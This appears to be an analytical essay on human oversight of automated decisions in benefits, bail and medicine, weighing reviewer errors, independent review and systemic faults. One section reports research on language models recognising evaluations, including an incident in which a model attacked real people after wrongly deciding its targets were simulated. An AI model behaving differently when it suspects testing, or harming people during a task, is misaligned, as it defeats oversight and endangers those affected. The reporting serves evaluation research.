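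The dominance problem is easy to fix. A designer can instruct the machine to consult the next most plausible theory when the favoured one allows several options. Fixing the neglect of stakes is much harder, because it requires a common scale for how bad a mistake is under different theories. In the bail example, suppose the court is 60% confident that a wrongful release is twice as bad as a wrongful detention, and 40% confident that it is ten times as bad. If a wrongful detention counts as one unit on both views, the expected harm is 284 for the cautious system and 320 for the lenient one. If a wrongful release instead counts as ten units on both views, a wrongful detention counts as five units on the first view and one on the second. The expected harm is then 812 for the cautious system and 704 for the lenient one. The ranking reverses, with the same ratios and confidence levels, because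 the assumption about what the two views have in common has changed, and neither view determines which assumption is right.

Cox acknowledges this difficulty and says nobody has solved it. That weakens the case against machines, since a judge hedging between theories would face the same problem. The remaining argument against them is about timing. Cox uses "scope of choice" for how much one decides at once, from choosing a set menu to ordering each dish separately. Building a machine in the usual way settles thousands of cases together, whereas a person can leave some questions open until a case raises them.

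This gives an applicant another reason to want a hearing. Huq argued that where the law fixes the relevant facts, nothing else an applicant says can matter. On Cox's account, other information can matter, because the applicant may point out something that the machine's theory ignores but a plausible rival theory treats as important. They might even give the official a reason to doubt the machine's theory.

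### Rules that people fix in advance

Cox concedes that people fix rules in advance too, and gives the example of drivers who learn not to swerve for squirrels because deciding in the moment tends to put the car in a ditch. The rule works badly for kangaroos, but it may still be worth having where kangaroos are rare.

Public agencies have a further reason to set fixed rules. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* explains that bureaucracies arose partly to stop decisions from depending on which official made them, or when. A caseworker with a detailed manual follows an objective that someone else chose. If caseworkers instead weighed rival theories of benefits law in every case, they would bring back the inconsistency that Coglianese hopes machines will remove.

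The reply succeeds where staff must follow the manual, because replacing them with software then removes no discretion. It is weaker where staff can depart from the manual. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an automated system for deciding who should get a state-provided caregiver, which asked whether the person had any foot problems. One assessor answered no, because the person was an amputee. An official who knew this would see that the answer defeated the purpose of the question, but could help only if they had the authority to set the result aside. Cox's argument therefore supports giving officials discretion, but offers little support for having a person whose only job is to approve what the machine produces.

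The argument also does not rule out every kind of machine. Cox discusses a newer approach, described by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a machine starts out uncertain about its objective, acts cautiously and asks people questions. A language model could also consider several readings of a regulation in each case without having any one built in. Cox doubts that a system that merely predicts what human judges would do could handle normative uncertainty in a principled way, but this is a doubt about machines' competence, and better machines might resolve it.

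### Hard choices

In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang proposes designing machines to recognise hard choices and bring in a person when one arises. She prefers this to banning machines that replace human decisions. She considers a ban unrealistic, since banks have used algorithms to decide on mortgages for years.

In Chang's sense, a choice is hard when the options are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang calls such options "on a par", and suggests that the choice between becoming a physician and becoming an architect may be an example. For many people, a slightly higher salary for architects would not settle the choice, as it would if the two careers were exactly equal. A machine that can only rank options as better, worse or equal cannot represent options that are on a par.

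Chang holds that when people are uncertain which option is better, nothing about the options themselves makes it wrong to flip a coin, but that in a hard choice flipping a coin is never permissible on that basis. The claim about uncertainty seems too strong. In the hospital case, the agency is uncertain which decision is right, but one possible mistake is far worse than the other, so flipping a coin would be a bad way to decide.

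The proposal is harder to apply to public decisions. Suppose a hardship panel has one grant left and two applicants, a carer whose washing machine has broken and an apprentice who needs tools. A scoring system might give them 81 and 80 points and award the grant to the carer. If the two claims are on a par, Chang's machine would refer the decision to the panel. But then neither award is better, so the panel can't improve the result and must be involved for some other reason, perhaps because someone should take a stand on what the grants are for. That reason is attractive for careers, because the person who chooses has to live with the choice. Here the panel chooses for other people, and the apprentice might reasonably prefer a lottery that gave both applicants an equal chance.

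There is also a practical risk that the machine would classify a hard choice as an easy one. The panel would see only the cases classified as hard, so the machine would decide this one itself, and nobody would know there had been anything to discuss.

### From testing to use

Evidence that a machine decides better usually comes from a test, and the results may not carry over to actual use. One reason is that the people it is used on may differ from those in the test. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find limited evidence on how particular risk tools perform across settings, and note that very few studies report calibration in the statisticians' sense. A tool that is well calibrated in one county could be badly calibrated in another where the police make more arrests.

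A newer reason is that general-purpose language models may recognise when they are being tested. Most of the risk tools now in use cannot do this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that they are mostly traditional statistical formulas, which give the same score for the same inputs whether or not anyone is evaluating them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that one language model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. The model may not have believed that it was being tested, and the figure does not show that it behaved any differently as a result. But good behaviour in a test is less reassuring when the model has considered that it might be in one. In tests that included Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and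 Claude Opus 4.7, UK AISI found that every model could reliably tell test scenarios from real use when asked to.

How much awareness of being tested changes behaviour is largely unknown. A forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. A review of the model's internal activity linked this awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the test transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

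A model that suspects it is being tested might behave well for that reason, or it might behave badly because it thinks nothing is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even when the model appears to think the situation is simulated.

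None of these tests involved benefits claims, so it is unclear how far the problem extends to them. But an agency that wanted to use a language model to decide claims would have reason to check. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 5% of eligible applicants in a test on old files, but checks live ones less thoroughly and wrongly refuses 8%. Among 10,000 eligible applicants, it would wrongly refuse 800 instead of 500. The agency could detect this by having staff decide a random sample of 400 live applications without seeing the model's answers. If the staff decided correctly, they would find about 32 wrongful refusals, rather than the 20 expected from the test. At five minutes a file, this would take about 33 hours, compared with 830 hours for reading every file. A bail court has no equivalent check, because rereading a detained defendant's file does not show what the defendant would have done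 if released.

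## When human review makes decisions more or less accurate

A person who reviews a machine's decisions can correct its mistakes, but can also overrule it when it was right. People who argue for human review usually count only the corrections. If the machine is accurate enough, even a fairly careful reviewer will introduce more mistakes than they correct.

### Corrections and new mistakes

Let *e* be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. The errors left after review are the ones the reviewer missed, *e*(1 − *h*), and the ones the reviewer introduced, (1 − *e*)*f*. So:

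final error rate = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if *eh* > (1 − *e*)*f*, meaning that the reviewer corrects more cases than they spoil.

In the benefits example, all 10,000 applicants qualify and the machine wrongly refuses 500 of them, so *e* is 5%. Suppose a caseworker reads every file, corrects 40% of the wrongful refusals and turns 5% of the correct payments into refusals. The caseworker restores 200 people's benefits but wrongly refuses 475 others, so wrongful refusals rise from 500 to 775, or 7.75%. Although the caseworker leaves 95% of the correct payments alone, the machine made 19 times as many correct decisions as wrong ones, so the new errors outnumber the corrections.

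This caseworker corrects as many errors as they introduce when *e* = *f*/(*h* + *f*), which is 0.05/0.45, or 11.1%. Their review makes decisions more accurate overall if the machine's error rate is higher than that, and less accurate if it is lower. Reviewers therefore have to be more careful when the machine is more accurate. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the mistakes made by a machine with a 5% error rate improves accuracy only if they spoil fewer than about one in 48 of its right outputs. If the machine's error rate falls to 1%, the limit is about one in 248.

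When there are only two possible decisions, review improves accuracy only if more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. Here the caseworker made 675 overrides, and 200 of them (30%) were right. An agency can estimate this share by re-examining a sample of overrides, without knowing how many errors the machine makes.

The same caseworker can be useful if they read fewer files. Suppose they review only the 1,000 files, out of 10,000, for which the machine's confidence is lowest, and the machine is wrong in 30% of them. The caseworker corrects 120 of these 300 errors but makes 35 of the 700 correct outputs wrong. Wrongful refusals across all files fall from 500 to 415, or 4.15%.

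| Files the caseworker reads | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| All 10,000 | 200 | 475 | 775 |
| The flagged 1,000 | 120 | 35 | 415 |
| A random 1,000 | 20 | about 48 | about 528 |

Reading only the flagged tenth of the files also cuts the work from about 830 hours to 83. If the caseworker read the other 9,000 files too, they would correct 80 more errors but introduce 440 new ones.

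The calculation assumes that each case has a right answer and that the caseworker is equally good on every file, flagged or not, at any time of day. It also assumes that *h* and *f* stay the same when *e* changes. The last assumption is doubtful, because people may check a machine less carefully once they learn it is usually right.

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose the 10,000 outputs are accusations of fraud and 500 of them are false. The same reviewer clears 200 innocent people and lets off 475 guilty ones. The number of errors still rises to 775, but the review does more good than harm if a false accusation is more than 2.375 times as bad as letting a guilty claimant off (475 divided by 200). In general, one multiplies each side of the condition by the harm of the type of error on that side. An agency can therefore defend a check that lowers accuracy if it is willing to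 say how much worse one type of error is than the other.

### Experiments on people and machines together

Most experiments don't report *h* and *f*, but many compare people alone, machines alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of individual results. A *g* of 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium. On average, combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than people or machines alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23).

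That second average includes both gains and losses. The combination outperformed both the person and the machine when the person was the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the machine alone when the machine was better (*g* = −0.54). In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, much as a reviewing caseworker would.

Two tasks from one of the pooled studies illustrate the division. In both, the machine was right 73% of the time and participants used the same interface. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the machine, four percentage points below the machine alone. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the machine, 17 points above the machine alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are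 also better at judging when to trust the machine. That would be a problem for the benefits agency, which wants to use the machine because it is better than the staff.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, caution that most of these older experiments tested simple classifiers from before the latest generation of AI models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), they used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. Much as before, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself. Results also varied widely between experiments, so neither average predicts what would happen in a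 particular benefits office.

The comparison with "the better partner" also differs slightly from the one an agency needs, which is with the machine alone. Where people are better than the machine, a combination can do worse than the people alone and still improve on the machine. The 2024 figure of −0.54 is closer to what an agency needs because it covers only cases where the machine was better.

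Some recent results are more favourable to people. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), the language model GPT-4o solved 71% of a set of problems alone, more than the average person, and people working with it did better still. Those people could contribute more than a reviewer who can only approve or override a decision. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the comparison doesn't establish that dividing the work caused the difference.

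*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 American doctors used a customised version of GPT-4 on up to six written cases about real patients. One group could consult the AI from the start, while the other first answered with conventional resources, such as medical databases, and then consulted it. Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for them and the proposed next steps without knowing whether a doctor or the AI had written each answer. Doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the AI second and 85% when they consulted it first.

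The AI alone scored 87% in the paper's detailed results and 90% in its abstract. Neither group of doctors scored significantly differently from the AI alone. The trial is good evidence that the AI improved the doctors' answers, but provides no evidence that the doctors improved the AI's. Since the AI-alone score is based on only 30 answers, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction.

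The formula also works when the AI gives the second opinion, in effect reviewing the doctor. In that arrangement, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Doctors working alone had left plenty to correct, so a second opinion had a good chance of helping.

### Judges who override a risk tool

The most detailed evidence from real decisions concerns bail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. A risk tool recommended release or detention, and the judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

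For each judge, the researchers calculated how many released defendants missed court or were arrested again, and compared this with an estimate of what would have happened if the tool had released the same share of defendants. They held the share fixed because a strict judge could otherwise look skilful just by releasing fewer people. To address the selective-labels problem, they relied on the court's roughly random assignment of cases to judges.

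About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. The misconduct rate among released defendants was on average 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been under the tool. Roughly 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although this estimate has a wide margin of error. Releasing everyone would have produced an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% among the defendants the judges released.

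The other 10% of judges beat the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar in the tool's data, but they differed in using information that the tool lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell. At its lowest, it was down by about 12 percentage points, according to a graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the American research organisation that published the working paper.

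Letting only the best judges override would be difficult, because the estimates are generally too imprecise to grade individual judges reliably, according to Angelova and colleagues. The differences between judges were not just luck, since a judge's record in the first half of the period helped predict their record in the second. Experience, political affiliation and legal training did not predict who would do well. The only characteristic that did was a background in law enforcement, and judges who had one were less likely to be in the stronger group.

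The study also tested a very limited form of human judgment. Judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video, usually lasted less than five minutes and rarely included questions to the defendant. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a judge could learn by listening to someone. They do show that giving officials the power to override does not ensure that they will use whatever a hearing might add.

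Another tool produced the opposite result. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, developed a method for comparing judges alone, judges with a tool and the tool alone, and applied it to a randomised trial of a pretrial risk assessment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the tool misclassified more defendants than the judges did and was unnecessarily harsh in recommending cash bail. Replacing the judges with the tool would have made decisions less accurate. Showing the judges its advice did not significantly change their error rates in a trial of 1,891 cases, even though they followed it 70% of the time.

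The two bail studies are compatible because they concern different tools, courts and decisions. The second illustrates why the assumption that the machine outperforms the judge needs checking each time. Neither study supports a general rule about whether judges' overrides help or hurt.

### Following too much and too little

The best-known explanation for failed oversight is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. It lowers *h*, because the reviewer lets mistakes through. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised study in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing the clinicians visual explanations did not remove the effect.

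People may review decisions less accurately when the AI helping them is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), the management scholar Fabrizio Dell'Acqua describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with help from AI of randomly assigned quality. Recruiters with the better AI assessed applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI. The recruiters with the better AI also put in less time and effort, and were more likely to simply accept its recommendation.

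The simple calculation leaves out the dependence between *e* and *h*. Suppose a machine wrongly refuses 10% of applicants, and alert caseworkers catch 60% of its mistakes without making any of their own. The final error rate is 4%. The agency then buys a machine that wrongly refuses only 5%, but the caseworkers become less alert and catch only 10% of its mistakes. The final error rate rises to 4.5%, even though the new machine makes half as many mistakes.

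Reviewers also make the opposite mistake. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written statements were true, including accounts of car accidents whose writers might have lied to get more insurance money. Each statement came with a verdict from a fictitious AI, which was right either 89% or 54% of the time. The accurate AI separated lies from truths with an AUC of 0.90, but participants who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. With the inaccurate AI, participants' performance did not differ significantly from the AI's.

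Participants deviated most from the AI's judgment when it was most confident that someone was lying. The researchers attribute this partly to people overrating their own ability to spot lies and partly to the social cost of accusing someone. Reluctance to accuse can be reasonable where false accusations do more harm than missed lies. But if participants had only demanded stronger evidence before calling anyone a liar, the AUC would have stayed at 0.90, because it doesn't depend on the threshold. They must also have made the AI's ranking of the statements less accurate by rejecting some correct verdicts and keeping some wrong ones.

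Experts can also rely too little on automated systems. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by the medical AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar about a study of 227 radiologists. By one measure, an AI was better than 78% of them at reading chest X-rays, but its help did not make them more accurate on average, because they gave its readings too little weight.

Automation bias is therefore a real risk, but it does not always occur. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign that judges over-rely on risk tools. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. The researchers randomly showed admissions officers a score from one of two similarly accurate models. The models put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but applicants whose officers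 saw the more favourable score were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted.

The officers evidently did not defer to the score, as supporters of professional judgment would hope, but it is harder to tell whether they used it well. Someone who ignored the score completely would produce the same result, and the experiment could not measure accuracy because no admissions decision is objectively correct. Lee and colleagues also summarise evidence on both sides. Staff screening calls about child welfare were less likely to follow a risk score when it was mistaken. In another experiment, human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

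Accuracy depends on whether a reviewer can tell the machine's good outputs from its bad ones. Telling staff to be more sceptical tends to raise both *h*, the share of wrong outputs they override, and *f*, the share of correct outputs they override. Telling them to trust the machine will lower both. A reviewer who overrides at random, so that *h* equals *f*, adds errors whenever the machine is right more than half the time, however sceptical or trusting they are.

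People may learn the difference if they find out how their decisions turned out. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave participants such feedback. Results tended to be better in those 10, especially where the AI also explained its outputs. The evidence is tentative because none of the experimenters deliberately varied feedback. A benefits agency could still act on it cheaply by reopening a sample of files and telling caseworkers which of their overrides were wrong.

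### Why confidence is an unreliable guide

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that following whichever is more confident, the person or the machine, can make decisions less accurate, even when each one's confidence exactly matches how reliable its judgments are. The same is true of every similar rule for combining their judgments.

Suppose a caseworker and a machine each estimate the chance that an applicant qualifies, and both only ever say 80% or 40%. There are 100 applicants:

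| Machine's estimate | Caseworker's estimate | Applicants | Number who qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |

Both are perfectly calibrated. Each estimates an 80% chance of qualifying for 50 applicants, of whom 40 qualify, and a 40% chance for the other 50, of whom 20 qualify. Either one deciding alone, paying at 80% and refusing at 40%, would be right about 70 applicants. They disagree about 20 applicants, none of whom qualifies. Because 80% is further from 50% than 40% is, the more confident party in each disagreement favours payment. Following that party means paying all 20 and being right about only 60 applicants overall. Averaging the estimates gives 60% in the disputed cases and leads to the same mistakes.

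The best rule here is to refuse whenever the two disagree, which gets 80 right. The agency couldn't learn this from the estimates alone and would have to look at how past disagreements turned out.

The theorem extends the example to any fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision. A rule that is never less accurate than the worse of the two parties, in any possible situation, must in effect always follow the same party. Many rules work well in practice without this guarantee, and an agency with records of how both parties performed on the same cases can find one. Without such records, it has no assurance that asking a person for a second opinion will help.

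The theorem has one exception that is useful for oversight. It is always safe to follow a calibrated party who is completely certain. A caseworker could therefore leave every decision to the machine except where it has made an obvious mistake, such as confusing an applicant with someone else of the same name. This makes *f* zero in the formula, so any correction improves accuracy. If the caseworker catches only 10% of the machine's wrongful refusals this way, the error rate falls from 5% to 4.5%.

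People can feel certain and still be wrong. The same caseworker would cancel the whole gain by wrongly changing just over 0.5% of the correct outputs. This kind of policy works best where the official can verify the mistake, for instance by checking a birth date, rather than relying on a strong impression.

### Judging independently

Another approach is to stop the machine from influencing the reviewer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure in which a person and a machine judge the case separately. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the machine's answer breaks the tie.

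Under this procedure, people overturn the machine only when both disagree with it. If each person is right with probability *p*, and everyone's mistakes are independent, then *h* = *p*² and *f* = (1 − *p*)². Two caseworkers who are each right 80% of the time would correct 64% of the machine's errors and spoil only 4% of its right outputs. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, the final error rate is 5.6%, slightly worse than the machine alone. If the caseworkers are right 85% of the time, the final error rate falls to about 3.5%. The procedure breaks even when each caseworker is right about 81% of the time. Two caseworkers who are considerably less accurate than the machine can therefore still reduce its error rate, which a single reviewer deciding independently could not do.

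Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice on ten datasets, covering over 41,000 human judgments about skin cancer, fake reviews, rearrest and other matters. The procedure was more accurate on all ten, by 4.45 percentage points on average. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The researchers simulated it by combining answers people had already given, so they did not test how a second person would behave when knowingly settling a dispute.

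Their averages also show how people given ordinary advice can do worse than the machine alone. The machine was wrong in 23% of cases. In about 10% of all cases, the machine was wrong and people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer, but in about 14%, the machine was correct and they kept their own wrong answer. These figures imply that *h* was about 45% and *f* about 18%, and that involving a person raised the error rate from 23% to between 26% and 27%.

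With the independent procedure, the second person overturned the machine correctly in about 6% of cases and incorrectly in about 6%, so the error rate stayed close to the machine's own 23%. Independence removed most of the accuracy loss that people caused. One reason it added little accuracy on average is that people and machines tend to find the same cases hard, so their mistakes are correlated. When the machine was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person sided with the machine slightly more than half the time.

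Keeping judgments separate is also difficult. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always comply and that the doctor's view had influenced its supposedly independent opinion. An agency that wants an independent judgment from a person or an AI system should withhold the other party's answer instead of giving an instruction to disregard it.

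### Choosing which decisions to review

Selective review improves accuracy only if enough of the selected outputs are wrong. For the caseworker in the first example, the share must exceed 11.1%. Rajpurkar proposes that AI handle the scans it can read with high confidence and that clinicians read the rest. Clinicians would see the AI's output only when they were unsure themselves.

This approach can miss errors because some machines assign high confidence to wrong decisions. In the example where a tenth of files are flagged, 200 of the 500 wrongful refusals are in files that nobody reads. These may include the cases where a person would be most useful. When an automated check confused Catherine Taylor's record with someone else's, the false data may not have lowered the system's confidence.

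A second way to select cases for review is by outcome, such as reviewing only refusals. If the 1,000 ineligible applicants from the earlier discussion of appeals are added to the 10,000 eligible ones, and the machine correctly refuses all 1,000, it refuses 1,500 people in total, a third of them wrongly. A caseworker who reads only refusals, with the same *h* and *f* as before, corrects 200 errors and wrongly pays 50 people, so total errors fall from 500 to 350. Accuracy can therefore justify requiring a person to read every refusal even though it cannot justify requiring a person to read every decision. But the result depends on how many ineligible people apply. If 50,000 had applied, only about 1% of refusals would be wrong, and the caseworker would correct 200 errors and introduce 2,500.

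Appeals let applicants choose which decisions are reviewed, and applicants may know about a mistake that the machine cannot detect. Appeals don't guarantee more accurate decisions either. In the earlier example, 29% of the appealed refusals were wrong, but the reviewer was easily persuaded and would have broken even only if just over 30% had been wrong. A reviewer who asked for documents would have had a much lower break-even point.

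Each method misses something, so an agency has good reason to combine them and also re-examine a small random sample of decisions. The sample measures how well the machine and its reviewers perform, so the person who checks it doesn't need the power to change individual decisions. Without the sample, the agency would not know whether its flags were finding the errors.

### What accuracy can still justify

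The most common accuracy-based defence of oversight, that a person should approve every decision in case the machine is wrong, is also the weakest. If the machine is accurate and the reviewer is ordinary, this is likely to add errors, or to change nothing if the reviewer starts approving decisions without reading them. The defence is much stronger when the machine is inaccurate. For example, almost any reviewer would have improved on the fraud findings that Michigan's MIDAS system made without staff involvement.

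There is also a good case for human review when the reviewer has relevant information that the machine lacks, as the stronger bail judges did. This is a reason to give officials time, access to the applicant and authority to act on what they learn. It does not justify a five-minute review by someone who sees only the machine's data. The reviewer's advantage may be temporary, because an agency can often add the missing information to the machine's inputs.

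If reviewers can't be relied on to stay alert, the safest assumption is that *h* is zero and all the machine's errors will get through. Because of this kind of complacency, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (2019) that such tools need to be significantly better than humans. A small advantage in tests can disappear in live use. Suppose that caseworkers alone would wrongly refuse 6% of eligible applicants and the machine wrongly refuses 5% in tests. If it wrongly refuses 8% in live use, as in the earlier example, and the caseworkers approve whatever it produces, the agency has made its decisions worse while appearing to have added a safeguard. If caseworkers alone would have wrongly refused 15%, the machine's 8% would still be an improvement.

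The rule leaves the size of the margin open. A machine that is safe with an inattentive reviewer is about as safe with none, so once a tool passes the test, accuracy is no longer much of a reason to have someone approve each decision. An agency that required review only for accuracy would have to keep checking its reviewers' overrides, and stop the reviews if most overrides were wrong.

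## Effects of oversight beyond the single decision

An agency might have outcome-based reasons to keep human review even though its reviewers make decisions less accurate. Reviewers may notice that the machine has developed a fault, for example, or keep up skills that the agency will need if the machine breaks down.

In the earlier example, the caseworker who read all 10,000 files raised wrongful refusals from 500 to 775. If the agency handles that many applications every month, reading every file must bring enough benefit beyond the individual decisions to make up for 275 extra wrongful refusals a month. The agency must also have no way to get the same benefit with fewer wrongful refusals.

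### Finding faults in the system

An automated system's performance can decline without anyone altering it, because the people or circumstances it deals with change. Engineers call this drift. A system can also have a fault that affects everyone in the same position. Reviewing individual decisions can help reveal these problems. For example, a caseworker who overturns three refusals for the same reason in one week has evidence that the system itself may be at fault.

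Suppose the machine mishandles a new allowance for foster carers and wrongly refuses all 20 foster carers among the month's 10,000 applicants. An auditor who checks 400 files at random has a 44% chance of seeing none of them. If the sample includes only one, that case might not stand out among some 20 other wrongful refusals. If ten of the 20 appeal to the same office, someone there will probably see the pattern. Appeals are therefore good at exposing narrow faults, while random samples are better at detecting a general decline, such as a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%.

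People have a mixed record of noticing faults. Objections exposed the fault in Michigan's MIDAS system, but very late. Crootof and colleagues report that after a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding, and they cite a news report that it reversed 44,000 cases.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a less encouraging case, in which hospitals were using a sepsis prediction model that an outside evaluation found only modestly better than guessing (AUC 0.63). Clinicians can recognise a prediction that plainly contradicts a patient's condition, but their routine use of the model did not reveal that its risk estimates had drifted and become unreliable across patients.

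A lack of complaints is also hard to interpret. Green (2021) points out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that many people have neither the means nor the knowledge to request a review. An agency that relied only on appeals might conclude that its machine was working well when the people harmed by the machine had given up.

Reading every file to find faults can add more wrongful refusals than it prevents. A year of it adds about 3,300. If a fault would add 300 a month until someone found it, reading every file is worthwhile only if it reveals the fault at least eleven months sooner than appeals and samples would. Reading a sample adds no errors. Whichever method the agency uses, someone has to collect the results and look for patterns, or each correction will help only one applicant.

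### When one system replaces many deciders

Ten caseworkers who each misjudge 5% of applicants will often misjudge different people, so an applicant misjudged by one may get a correct decision from another. If ten offices use the same machine, with the same 5% error rate, anyone it misjudges will get the wrong decision at every office.

If ten lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of the same 10,000 creditworthy borrowers, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten refuse a particular borrower is about one in ten trillion. A foolish rule at one lender does little harm to a borrower who can get a loan from another. But if all ten use the same model, they all refuse the same 500 people. Some philosophers argue that the scale of this exclusion needs justifying, even if no single refusal wrongs anyone.

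This gives a reason to prefer deciders who make more mistakes. Suppose there are only two lenders, and the staff at each wrongly refuse 8% of creditworthy borrowers, again independently. The staff make 1,600 wrongful refusals in total, compared with 1,000 if the lenders share the model, but only 64 people are refused by both lenders, compared with 500. Using staff is better, despite the extra mistakes, if being unable to get a loan from either lender is much worse than having to apply twice.

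Real loan officers are not independent, since they read the same credit records and may have the same prejudices. Adding a reviewer who sees the model's answer restores even less variety, because the answer will influence the review. Competition between software companies does not guarantee different mistakes either, since rival companies often train their models on the same data.

Another remedy requires no human reviewers. Many prediction problems have several solutions that are about equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. If each lender picked one of these models at random for each application, few borrowers would be refused everywhere, and accuracy would hardly suffer. Applicants to a benefits agency have nowhere else to apply, so the agency could instead offer anyone it refuses a fresh decision from a caseworker who hasn't seen the machine's answer. This would require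 a caseworker only when someone asks.

### Insurance against rare, large failures

Crootof and colleagues list resilience among the roles a person can fill, which means taking over or stopping the system when it malfunctions. Such a safeguard against rare failures can be worth having even if it makes ordinary decisions slightly worse.

If a faulty software update made the machine refuse all 10,000 eligible applicants in one month every ten years, it would cause 9,500 more wrongful refusals than usual. Over the same ten years, a caseworker who read every file would add 33,000. Even if the caseworker were certain to prevent the mass refusal, the review would do more harm than good unless a refusal in that month was about three and a half times as bad as an ordinary one. It might be, because food banks and helplines that can help 500 families might be overwhelmed by 10,000.

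But a supervisor could see the share of refusals jump from 5% to 100% and halt the batch without opening a file. The agency would then have a person overseeing each batch instead of each decision. Checking only the totals would miss a fault that left them unchanged, such as one that paid the right number of people but chose the wrong ones. Reviewing a few files before releasing the batch would probably catch that kind of fault.

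Transport accidents show that having a person present is not enough. Crootof and colleagues describe two Boeing 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people. The pilots were there to take over, but their training materials did not adequately explain the automated flight-control system, and the aircraft did not give them the information they needed about what the system was doing. In 2017, the captain of the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards against unintended transfers of steering control. This attempt to put people back in control contributed to a collision with another vessel that killed ten sailors.

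Slowing decisions down can also limit the harm from errors. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could reduce the risks of high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade. Likewise, if the benefits agency released its decisions over five days, someone could stop a faulty batch after 2,000 people had received theirs. A timer could impose the same delay, but it would help only if someone was watching for errors.

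### Keeping human skill

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge identified an "irony of automation": the more a system does, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they need to take over, so they are least prepared to intervene when it matters most. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this idea to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

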